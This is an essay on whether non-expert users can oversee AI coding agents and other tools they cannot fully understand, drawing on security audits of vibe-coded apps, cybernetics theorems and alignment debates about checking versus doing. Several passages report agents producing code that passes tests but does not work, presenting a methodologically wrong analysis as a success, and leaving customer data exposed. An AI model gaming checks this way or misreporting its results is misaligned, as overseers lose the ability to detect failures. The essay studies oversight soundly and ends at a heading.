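# Can users competently oversee AI tools they do not fully understand?

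## What does it mean to oversee a tool you do not fully understand?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch and judge what an AI system does so that they can notice and deal with its failures. Engineers and psychologists have studied for decades how trained operators supervise automatic machinery in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories. The users of today's AI tools (the people who give a tool a task and receive the result) often have no such training, and many ask for work they could not have produced themselves. Companies that sell the tools tell users to check the results, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems. How well a person can oversee a tool more competent than they are depends a good deal on what kind of understanding they lack.

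### A shop owner and a coding agent

Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop, who cannot program, wants customers to book repairs online, leave a name and phone number, and pay a deposit. She describes this in a few sentences to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software by itself, and minutes later she has a working website. To test it, she books a repair under a made-up name, pays the deposit with her own card, cancels, and gets her money back. Now she has to decide whether to put the site's address on the shop door. Nobody else will check the site, so she is the coding agent's overseer as well as its user, which means she has to notice and correct its failures.

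The shop owner is invented, but she has real counterparts. According to Financial Express' *Who is Scott Klipper?*, Klipper, a New York hedge fund executive with no background in software engineering, built an early version of a service that matches parents with caregivers for short errands within a week. The faults he ran into were easy to see, such as pages that did not connect and functions that did not work. Mancas and Mancas (2026) describe a closer match in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*. One of them, a primary-school teacher in Bucharest who has never programmed, asked a Google tool for an application to manage school trips. The tool built it in about 7 minutes, but she and her co-author, a database specialist, spent more than 24 working hours testing it. He also added four technical requirements to her description before she submitted it, so she had more help than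 the shop owner has.

Such requests are ordinary by late 2026. Klipper used Lovable, a Swedish platform that turns plain-language descriptions into web applications. The company reports more than 50 million projects so far and 1.2 million new ones a week, according to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites the company's figures from early in the year, which were more than eight million users and over 100,000 new applications a day. AI-written applications are often substantial. The same paper draws on a collection of 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90 per cent of the code. The median one had 8,254 lines in 100 files and a recorded history of little more than eight days, and about 11 per cent of the collection was live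 on the public internet.

The owner's test would miss a whole class of faults in software like this. A silent defect is an error in finished work that sets off no warning and passes the available checks. CzechCrunch's *Do košíku šlo zboží za 100 tisíc, ale strhla se jen koruna* gives an example from an online shop for gift vouchers: a buyer could alter the order data during payment and get vouchers worth 100,000 crowns for a single crown, because the server never compared the two amounts. An honest test purchase would have gone through without a hitch. (The story comes from the founder of a firm that sells audits of such applications, so he has a reason to tell it.)

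Deng and colleagues audited 200 of the live applications for these defects. AI auditors proposed vulnerabilities, and two human experts confirmed each one. The audit found at least one vulnerability in 91 per cent of the applications, and 64 per cent had a fault in access control, the checks on who may see or change what. The researchers chose applications by the share of AI-written code, regardless of the maker's skill, so the figures cover programmers' projects as well as those of people like the owner.

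Scans from outside give a rougher picture. Cybernews reports that the German security firm Crissy Field tested 34,545 Lovable projects that keep their data at the hosting service Supabase, and 24,664 of them returned records without any login. Some of those records are surely harmless, such as a shop's opening hours. The 7,403 sites with readable email addresses are a better measure. The leaking sites included restaurants and event organisers whose customer orders anyone could open. Another security firm, Red Access, counted about 5,000 items with sensitive corporate data among 380,000 publicly accessible ones, or a little over one per cent, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). The owner's site may well be fine, but she cannot tell whether it is.

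### What an agent is

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) defines a software agent as a program that autonomously plans and acts to accomplish a user's goals, using tools and interacting with its environment. This excludes programs that only complete the line a programmer is typing. In an agent, a language model interprets the request and breaks it into steps, and connected software carries them out, for example by writing files, running code or setting up a database.

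In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that the user of an agent delegates both the task and the discretion to decide how to do it. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. Things can go wrong when the agent turns the goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. The shop owner asked for bookings and deposits. It didn't occur to her to say who may read the customer list, but the finished site still determines who can.

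### Three things the owner may lack

People would say that the owner "does not understand" her tool, which can mean three things. She may be unable to do the work herself, which here is writing a booking system. She may be incapable of verification, which is deciding whether a piece of work is correct. Or she may not know how the tool arrived at the result, including what steps it took and what it assumed. A person can have any of these limitations without the others. The competence gap is the difference between what a tool can do in a task and what its overseer can do or judge in that task. It does not include ignorance of the tool's procedure.

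The Bucharest teacher could not have written her application, but she could judge a good part of it. Her share of the testing was how it behaved in use, where there were many faults. The calendar for entering birth dates blocked dates that made a child too old, but a user who typed the date by hand could enter anything, including a date in the future. The application also accepted the same trip twice for the same class on the same day, and a trip in the year 1. A person can see that these are wrong without knowing how to program. Applications with screens and buttons suit this kind of checking. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) points out that their behaviour can be easy to evaluate even when they are hard to build. Her co-author handled the design of the database and its queries, which she could not have judged well.

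Being skilled at a task does not guarantee that someone can judge a particular result. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers who use agents in their jobs, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers still found the agents' code difficult to review, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is risky because agents sometimes produce changes that pass the tests but do not work.

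Passi and Singh observed a case in a computational biology laboratory that shows users can have both kinds of competence without understanding the procedure a tool followed. The scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. They knew how to do the analysis, and they had set a range that a correct answer had to fall within. The agent's numbers fell within that range, so the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. They then went through its steps and found that it had used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same procedure could have given a wrong number for another set of flies.

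Someone can also understand a tool without being able to judge its results. An engineer who helped build the coding agent might follow every step it took for the repair shop and still not know that a puncture takes a quarter of an hour and a gear hub can take an afternoon. He could not say whether the booking slots make sense, but the shop's owner can tell at a glance. For most tasks, people can judge some parts of the result and not others, so it is too crude to ask whether somebody can judge the result.

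### Oversight and control

Regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish them by timing and purpose. Control happens before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, through technical limits or a person who can block an action. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and aims to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to prevent future ones.

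The owner exercises control when she sets up the agent so that it cannot publish anything without her approval. Going through the week's bookings on Saturday and phoning two customers who got the same slot is oversight. Her test before the launch falls between the two. Manheim and Homewood class such checks as preventive oversight, which they say needs control to have any effect. Finding a fault before the launch helps her only if she can hold the launch back. If an agent does something irreversible before it asks, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes the exchange as notification rather than control.

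Oversight and control are not always easy to tell apart. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where a human inspector rejects bad products. One can describe the inspector as overseeing a separate machine, or as a control within a single system that includes the machine. They leave the choice to management, but ask whoever runs the system to state which method of supervision they rely on and how it is supposed to work.

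Both kinds of oversight depend on detecting failures. Manheim and Homewood distinguish two reasons a reviewer may miss a mistake, which are that people are fallible and that she may lack the understanding needed to find mistakes of that type. Further review helps only with the first. If the shop owner overlooks a double booking on a busy Saturday, she may catch it on Sunday. But she could look at her site every evening for a year without discovering that strangers can download her customer list, because no page she visits would show it. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee an agent's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often miss the effects of such changes. This does not settle whether a supervisor must be as capable as what they supervise.

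### The four conditions applied

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, measure oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They argue that a person can intervene only if they understand that action is necessary and have the power to take it. Passi and Singh divide these requirements more finely, into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They count control as part of effective oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood treat it as separate from oversight. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Passi and Singh mean preventive oversight, which requires control on either account.

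Knowledge means an adequate grasp of what the system can do, where its limits lie and how it tends to fail. The owner knows a great deal about repairs but nothing about databases, and she could hardly anticipate some failures. Supabase has a mechanism that controls which visitors may read which records. Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles* explains that the company switched it on by default for tables that people create in its graphical editor, but not for tables that software creates through its programming interface, which coding agents use. The security firm UpGuard found 16,326 databases that outsiders could read, and concluded that agents had built these sites without the humans knowing about the settings.

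Observation means seeing and interpreting the agent's steps and assumptions as well as its output. The owner sees finished pages. She may be able to open the agent's record of its work, but it is largely code and commands. Even if it were in plain language, she might not be able to follow it. Passi and Singh cite a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents.

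Control is the power to direct the work by limiting the agent's access to files and accounts, forbidding some actions, and requiring approval for others. The owner can use these settings without programming, provided she knows what to forbid. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch errors in the details the plan leaves out. For example, the owner is right to approve the plan "Customers log in to see their bookings", but she cannot tell from it whether the code for every part of the site actually checks the login.

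Intervention means pausing, redirecting, undoing or shutting down the work in time. The owner has more of this than of the other three conditions, since she can take the site offline whenever she likes. But knowing when to do so depends on the other conditions. Passi and Singh find that the makers of agents mostly supply means of intervention, and sometimes of control, while neglecting knowledge and observation. This is partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. It also matters when the owner gets involved. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) divides an agent's run into specification, action and inspection, and describes a form of oversight in which the user exercises control before and after the action rather than during it. For the owner, that means exercising control through the wording of her request and the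 test before launch.

### Automation bias

An overseer who could catch an error may still not look for it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Passi and Singh argue that an agent that works correctly most of the time can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent.

Several habits of people who build software with AI look like automation bias. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of non-academic sources, lists accepting code on the assumption that it works, concluding from one successful run that it is correct, and leaving the AI to find its own mistakes. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites an observation from livestreamed sessions, in which one user copied 31 consecutive error messages back to the AI without trying to understand them.

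I would be too quick, however, to put all of this down to bias.

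## Must a supervisor be at least as capable as what they supervise?

A user who copies error messages back to an AI without reading them may be complacent. But he may also be unable to make sense of them, in which case it won't help to tell him to be more careful. A stronger claim is that nobody, however careful, can oversee a tool more capable than they are. The case for it is easier to judge with its premises written out:

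1. An overseer has to notice the tool's failures and correct them.
2. Nobody can notice a failure in work they could not have done.
3. Nobody can correct failures without at least as many different responses as there are ways for things to go wrong.
4. Capability is a single scale, so a tool that is more capable than its overseer beats her at everything oversight requires.
5. The overseer has only her own abilities to work with.

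If all five premises are true, a person cannot oversee a tool more capable than they are. The first premise almost defines oversight, but it leaves open how many failures the overseer has to notice. If oversight only has to reduce harm, as Gaube and colleagues hold, an overseer who catches only some failures still achieves something.

People can sometimes notice a failure in work they could not have done, so the premise that nobody can is false as stated. The Bucharest teacher could tell that a school trip in the year 1 was a mistake, though she could not have programmed the application that accepted it. How often checking is easier than doing is a separate question. The other three premises need more work.

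### Nine disturbances and three responses

The premise about responses has a theorem behind it. W. Ross Ashby was one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of regulation and control in machines and living things. In 1956 he published the law of requisite variety, in which "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. Disturbances threaten to push a system away from where it should be, a regulator responds to each one, and the disturbance and the response together determine the outcome. The law is an inequality:

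log V(outcomes) ≥ log V(disturbances) − log V(responses)

A dial has the numbers 1 to 9 in a circle, and something knocks it to one of them. An overseer who wants it at 1 can see where it is, and she may leave it alone or turn it back by one or two. The table shows where the dial ends up in each case. The last column shows the results of a strategy that minimizes the number of different outcomes.

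| Dial starts at | Leave it | Back one | Back two | Result of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

She can bring the dial to 1 from only the first three positions. No strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes, because each number occurs only once in each response's column. Three responses can therefore bring at most three starting positions to the same number, so the nine positions must lead to at least three different numbers. In the law's terms, this minimum is log 9 − log 3 = log 3.

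The bicycle repair shop owner's coding agent can get a booking site wrong in thousands of ways, but she can only accept the site, reject it or ask for a change in plain words. If the law applied to her without qualification, most of those faults would get through.

But the law applies only if no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances. The dial meets this condition because turning back by one from two different numbers always leads to two different numbers. A button that set the dial to 1 from any position would not meet it. The button's column in the table would contain 1 nine times, and this single response would deal with all nine disturbances, or any larger number of them. Ashby also proved a more general version, in which the same outcome may occur up to k times in a column and the lower limit drops by log k. With the button, k is 9 and the limit falls below zero,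 so the law no longer rules anything out.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopaedia entry by Heylighen and Joslyn on Principia Cybernetica Web, makes the same correction. A controller can have less variety than the disturbances it faces if there is buffering, meaning any reduction in variety that happens without a matching response. Heylighen and Joslyn note that people often overlook this when they cite the law. Their example is a bacterium that finds food and escapes poisons in a complicated environment, although it can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements.

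A stop or undo button works in the same way. If the shop owner takes her site offline, it does no further damage and customers have to phone, whatever the fault was. But she loses the use of the site, so she wants to do this only when something is wrong, and she needs information to know when that is. Ashby also stated his law in terms of communication, saying that a regulator can achieve no more than the information it passes on allows. The owner needs only a reliable yes or no to "is something wrong?", but a silent defect does not give her even that. Some damage also cannot be undone. Taking the site offline will not bring back a customer list that strangers have already copied.

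The owner can also reduce the number of disturbances. If the dial can only land on 1, 2 or 3, three responses are enough to bring it back to 1 every time. She does something similar when she tells the agent to send customers to a payment company's own page instead of writing payment code. She can also keep the site from asking for phone numbers, so that it has none to leak.

The law also concerns the number of possibilities, not capability. A brilliant system that can only answer yes or no has two possible outputs, while a poor one with access to the shop's bank account and email can cause trouble in many ways. A tool being more capable than its overseer therefore doesn't by itself mean that it produces more variety than the overseer can handle. That also depends on what the tool is allowed to access, which the person who sets it up partly controls.

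### What the good regulator theorem proves

Another result from cybernetics, the good regulator theorem, seems to require that the overseer understand the tool. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved it in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. If every good regulator has to be a model of what it regulates, a shop owner with no model of her software would seem unable to oversee it well.

Much depends on what Conant and Ashby mean by "good" and "model". They consider a system with a set of states S, a regulator with a set of responses R, and outcomes Z that the state and the response determine together. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are:

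H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is the same every time. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's states, and "model" here means only that function.

To prove this, suppose that one of the best regulators sometimes responds to the same state in two ways, with different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one outcome to the other, in whichever direction makes the two more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator could not have been one of the best. All of such a regulator's responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single response for each state without changing the results.

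By this definition, the strategy for the dial is a model. It is a list of nine entries ("at 2, turn back one") that somebody could follow without knowing what the dial is for or what moves it. The strategy for the reset button, "always press the button", is an even simpler model. It is also a function of the system's states, but it gives the same action for every state and so contains no information about the system.

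Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models in this sense, but note that these are needlessly complex. Their definition of regulation includes a set of good outcomes, but they measure success by entropy, which does not distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. A booking site that loses every booking therefore scores perfectly, with an entropy of zero. The theorem also doesn't show how badly an imperfect regulator will do, and the owner will be an imperfect one. She can conclude from it that her reactions should depend on the state of the site. Conant and Ashby drew a larger conclusion, that a brain which regulates successfully and efficiently must learn by forming models of its environment. That may well be true, but a list of stimuli and reactions would count as a model in the sense they proved.

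### Is capability a single scale?

The way AI systems fail doesn't fit well with the premise that capability is a single scale. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on questions that people find easy. In one, a model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign. In another, it has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them. Several models from different companies got these wrong, yet AI models have performed at gold-medal level in the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest for university teams.

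The researchers, all at Google, collected elementary AI errors that people had shared on social media. They expanded these into a trial set of 500 questions, sorted them into 23 basic skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. Each new question had to test only one skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The question also had to be easy to explain and easy for a person to solve without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to be one that would look absurd. The finished exam has 544 questions covering 20 skills, in families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family consists of one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

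Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter measure, which requires consistent success across repeated attempts and across the variations in a family, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Faisal identifies the top scorer as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The five scored 100 per cent when one success in several attempts was enough, so they evidently had the abilities the questions call for but did not use them reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual perception than on text.

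Each original question was included because some model had failed it, so the questions are not a fair sample of easy tasks. Error rates on everyday easy questions are probably lower, and people would also make occasional mistakes if they had to answer every question several times. Even so, if AI models can reach gold-medal level in a world programming final and still miscount coffee mugs, then being more capable overall does not mean being more capable at everything, and an ordinary person may catch mistakes that a very strong model makes.

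This may not help an overseer much. When the best models get 97 in 100 easy questions right, she has to check many correct answers to find a wrong one. Her advantage must also apply to the kind of failure that occurs. The shop owner will see that a button covers the opening hours on her phone's screen, which a model might miss, but looking at the screen won't show her that strangers can read the database.

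### How people direct experts they cannot follow

Overseers can use other people's abilities as well as their own, contrary to the remaining premise. Patients choose surgeons, employers hire lawyers and engineers, and ministers who could not run a power station decide which ones to build. Ashby concluded from his law that even a dictator regulates only as much of a country as one man can. Governments overcome this limit by working through many people, each of whom handles a small part of the work.

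Someone who hires an expert still has to decide which one to trust. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, without knowing enough to judge their reasons. Goldman thought she could still watch how the two argue and notice whether one can answer the other's objections. She could also find out what other experts think, what credentials the two have from people able to judge them, whether either has an interest in a particular answer, and how good their track records are.

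An expert's track record can be useful to a novice who understands nothing of the expert's method, because many claims become easy to check later. In Goldman's example, a novice cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of when an eclipse will occur, but she can look up on the day and see whether it does. If the astronomer has been right about twenty eclipses, the novice has good reason to trust the next prediction.

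A second opinion is useful only to the extent that it is independent of the first. Suppose a reviewer approves nine in ten sound websites and three in ten faulty ones. Her approval is three times as likely for a sound site, so it triples the odds that the site is sound, for example from even to three to one. A reviewer who just repeats the first expert's approval would do so whether the site was sound or faulty, so the odds would not change. Goldman made this point about followers of a guru, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many of them there are.

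Other safeguards don't require the novice to judge anyone. Liability gives a builder a reason to get the wiring right even if the customer will never look behind the wall. Someone buying a standard product such as aspirin relies on tests by specialists and on the experience of millions of earlier buyers.

*Supervising unreliable experts*, by yondonfu, lists organisations' own versions of these methods, which are reporting lines, peer review, retrospectives and red-team exercises, in which colleagues try to break a piece of work. A manager who takes part in them learns which questions an expert would ask, and slowly picks up enough of the subject to miss fewer mistakes. yondonfu thinks the same would hold for people who supervise AI models. This is a blogger's argument rather than a finding, but most people who have worked under a good non-specialist manager will recognise it.

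### Wentworth's doubts about outsourcing

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), doubts that novices direct experts successfully. His March 2023 post, *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, opens with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains at length that nobody can draw them, and the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth thinks this is what normally happens when people outsource mental work they could not have done themselves. They ask for something incoherent, or they get something that only looks right, and they cannot tell.

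Jonathan Paulson objected in the comments that this argument proves far too much, since people successfully outsource mental work all the time and most white-collar jobs consist of it. Wentworth replied that the large majority of common cases meet at least one of three conditions: the client could have done the work, like a software manager who used to be a programmer; the real aim is to keep up appearances in front of people who don't know better; or the client is buying something highly standardised, such as a simple will or mortgage. He allowed that outsourcing sometimes works in other cases and claimed only that problems are the default. He attributed the successes mostly to standardisation and to other experts who can tell when a colleague is wrong. For example, placebos easily fool patients, but other doctors have at least some idea of what should work.

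Paulson then brought up Tim Cook, who could not design an iPhone alone, and the head of Boeing, who could not design an aeroplane. Wentworth answered that the client only needs to be able to do each individual piece of the work, down to the level of standard parts. He guessed that Steve Jobs more or less met this standard, that Cook does not, and that this is a major reason Apple has had no comparable success since. He expects Boeing's planes to be "wildly suboptimal".

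This reply makes his claim hard to test, because he can dismiss any success as either standardised or suboptimal. It also sets a higher bar than oversight requires. Perhaps a better-led company would build much better planes, but passengers mostly want the plane to land safely. A person who oversees an AI tool is in a similar position.

Wentworth's most relevant example is his uncle, who runs a septic-tank business and hired someone to write a simple app for keeping track of customers. The app is a mess. Simon Fischer pointed out that people who can't program can still see that software is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed. But his uncle could not tell a competent developer from an incompetent one beforehand, and he could not afford to pay one after another to build the whole app until he found someone good.

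That obstacle is much smaller for users of AI tools, because a coding agent works so fast that its user can throw away several versions in an afternoon. This helps with faults she can see, but extra versions are no use if she can't tell whether strangers can read the database.

The commenter DirectedEvolution gave the most useful answer to Wentworth. Apollo 11 was very hard to engineer, but anyone could see that the astronauts had landed on the moon and come home. Kennedy could have offered 500 million dollars to whoever managed it, without knowing anything about rockets. DirectedEvolution argued that a non-expert can outsource a project if its success is easy to recognise, a believable reward attracts people able to do it, and it can be done at all. Louis XV of France had money and status to offer for a smallpox vaccine, but his era had no standard way to test whether a treatment worked.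 Wentworth agreed with most of this but disagreed about what it implies for alignment research, because he expects people to get better at judging such work as they learn more about the subject.

The moon landing shows that a complete novice can tell that an extraordinary piece of work has succeeded when success is a visible event, but not that the novice can rule out hidden faults. Nine months after Apollo 11 returned, an oxygen tank exploded aboard Apollo 13. The shop owner's test purchase has the same limit, because it showed that an honest booking works but could not show what a hostile visitor might do.

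### Which of these supports exist for AI tools

AI models have track records in the form of test scores and other users' opinions, but these go out of date quickly. Kelly and colleagues selected their questions in May and June 2026 with a panel of models that included GPT-5.5, and by late November the top scorer was GPT-6.2 Astra. A surgeon's record over twenty years still applies because the same person is operating. Track records also include only the failures that somebody has noticed. An agent can have an excellent reputation even if half the websites it builds leak data, as long as nobody finds out.

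Second opinions have become very cheap, since the owner can paste her site's code into another company's model and ask what is wrong with it. Such a review can find real faults, as it did in Deng and colleagues' audit. But the owner has no human experts to confirm the findings, as Deng and colleagues had, and she does not know how independent the second model is. The neon sign and the coffee mugs defeated models from more than one company, so at least some of their weaknesses overlap. (Researchers have also tried having AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.)

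Liability protects the user of an AI model less than it protects the client of a human professional. A web developer who leaves a customer list open may lose clients or end up in court, and she knows this while she works. An AI model has no licence or income to lose. The company that sells it does, but that company has told the user to check the results.

Standardisation is the support that a coding agent most clearly takes away. Repair shops that rent the same booking service all run the same software, so a fault that one shop finds can be fixed for everybody, and the provider has specialists who look for faults before customers do. The agent writes new code for each customer, so even if the owner's site does exactly what a rented service does, she is the only person who has tested it. She can recover some of this protection by having the agent build the site from standard parts, with established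 companies handling the payments and logins. The code that connects the parts would still be new, and a mistake there could expose her customers' data even if every part is sound.

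## When is it easier to check work than to do it?

Somebody should check the code that connects the parts of the repair shop's site, but the owner could not have written any of it. People can check some kinds of work that they could not do themselves. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but someone with no skill at sudoku can check a finished one in a couple of minutes by confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

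The gap can be much wider with numbers. To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, a person with a calculator might divide it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would get a whole number on the 23rd attempt. Someone who is told that the answer is 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. Finding the factors of a number with several hundred digits can take a vast amount of computing, but a laptop can multiply them together in an instant.

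In both cases the solver tries many possibilities that fail, and the checker only has to look at the one that worked. Both puzzles also have a short rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. A booking site has no such rule, so it is less obvious that checking the site is easier than building it.

### Christiano, Wentworth and a pile of sand

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, thinks that checking work is usually easier than doing it. He argues from everyday experience that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch a fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell a program is useful to them without being able to write it. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same case in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He says spectators can see who is winning a match they couldn't play in,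 and buyers can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. Leike allows some exceptions. For example, signing your name is easier than judging whether a given scribble is your signature.

John Wentworth, the sceptic about outsourcing, thinks people get the intuition that checking is easier than doing from a biased sample of problems. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly all of them believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems in NP take far longer to solve than to check. But NP includes only problems that are easy to check. Wentworth's counterexample is a problem where checking is harder than doing. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints "hello", but it can be extremely hard to tell whether somebody else's program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no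 method can do this for every program.

Christiano replied that Wentworth could have made the same point with a pile of sand. If asked for a pile more than six inches tall, Christiano can make one of twelve inches. If someone brings him a pile of 6.0000001 inches, he needs very precise instruments, and a definition of "tall", to know whether it qualifies. But he can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, he can send back any program if he can't easily see that it stops. Whoever delegates the work can insist on a result that is easy to check.

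Wentworth thought borderline cases were a side issue. In his view, checking gets hard when a claim has to hold for every possible input, and harder still when an adversary is looking for the one input where it fails. His example is that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. A commenter on Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) argued that this is because people who write code can stick to techniques they understand well, while people who check it have to deal with whatever the writer came up with.

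Christiano agreed that a flaw can be very hard to find in someone else's code, but said it is usually easy to recognise once someone has pointed it out. If a reviewer's explanation is too technical, the reviewer can demonstrate the attack for everyone to see. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest to write innocent-looking code that hides a malicious trick, and thought laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks after an explanation. He asked for examples where they could not. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of them was weak evidence.

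Christiano's argument works much better for the shop owner when a reviewer reports a problem than when a reviewer reports none. A reviewer who says that strangers can read her customer list can prove it in a minute by reading out a few names, but one who says that they can't has nothing comparable to show her. Another participant in the discussion made the similar objection that fixing reported problems one by one doesn't show when the last one is gone.

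### "Easier" and "easy"

In the 2024 post, Wentworth traced most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to this question. He looked at things around his house, such as his keyboard, chair and refrigerator, and guessed that if he researched any of them in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. In his clearest example, he sits at a desk where the screen is at slightly the wrong height, adjusts his neck without thinking, and only works out hours later why it hurts.

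Several people answered that Wentworth had picked odd evidence. One pointed out that it is much easier to tell that a chair is comfortable, or that a water bottle doesn't leak, than to make either. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, said that Wentworth was attacking the wrong claim, since Christiano claims that checking is easier than doing, not that checking is easy. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against Christiano only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Mark Xu, who has written with Christiano, added that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy in general, and that Christiano considers hiring difficult because it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job.

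Xu also accused Wentworth of switching between the modest claim that some properties are hard to check and the much bolder claim that most of the important ones are. Wentworth said he didn't need the bolder claim. He argued that people cannot hand the work over if their survival depends on even one property of an AI system that they cannot check. On reflection, he was also willing to defend something close to the bolder claim, on the grounds that people can readily outsource whatever is easy to check, so achieving the important properties that are hard to check becomes the main bottleneck.

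Shah's distinction settles a good part of the dispute but doesn't help the owner much. She cannot write booking software, so nearly any check is easier for her than doing the work, even checks far beyond her ability. She needs to know whether she can do a given check. Wentworth's remark about bottlenecks fits her case fairly well. The agent gave her everything she could see for almost no effort, but it is still unclear who can read the database.

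Whether work is easier to check than to do can also depend on the size of the piece. One commenter described getting lost when a colleague steps in to write the next part of the commenter's program. Even after an explanation, the commenter would probably rather have written that part alone. Reviewing a finished feature, by contrast, takes much less time than building it. But it is often hard to judge whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and a few months of use may be the only real test.

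### Questioning an AI within a limited budget

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask what a person can establish by questioning an AI whose argument she could not have produced. They build on interactive proofs from theoretical computer science, in which a weak verifier questions an all-powerful prover who may be lying. The classical theory assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake, but Zhang and colleagues allow the person to make mistakes when she checks an answer and an honest AI to answer badly.

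The claim stays fixed during the review, for example "this conference schedule has no conflicts". In each round the person asks for a detail, the AI supplies it, and she checks it. If a check fails, she rejects the claim. If it passes, she adds to a running score of the evidence, and she accepts the claim once the score reaches a threshold that she set in advance. If she runs out of time or energy before then, she rejects it. Three numbers describe a round:

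- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when she carries it out correctly, whatever the AI answers.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries the check out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives her an adequate answer about a true claim.

In the worst case, every check she bungles comes out as a pass. A false claim then survives a round with a probability of at most

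q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The score starts at 1, and she divides it by q̄ after each pass. If she is willing to accept a false claim with probability δ, she sets the threshold at 1/δ, which is 20 for a tolerance of 5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds, where k is the number of rounds she needs to reach the threshold:

P(she accepts a false claim) ≤ δ

P(she accepts a true claim) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × aₖcₖ

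The first bound follows from the same reasoning as a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with one pound and stakes everything in each round. He either loses it all or multiplies it by 1/q̄, and he wins with a probability of at most q̄, so on average he never gains. He therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. The same reasoning limits a false claim's chance of getting through, however cleverly the AI adapts its answers. The second bound holds because a true claim gets through if nothing goes wrong in any round, and the probability of that is at least the product.

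More rounds make it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but each round also adds a chance that a mistake will cause a true claim to be rejected.

### Freivalds' test

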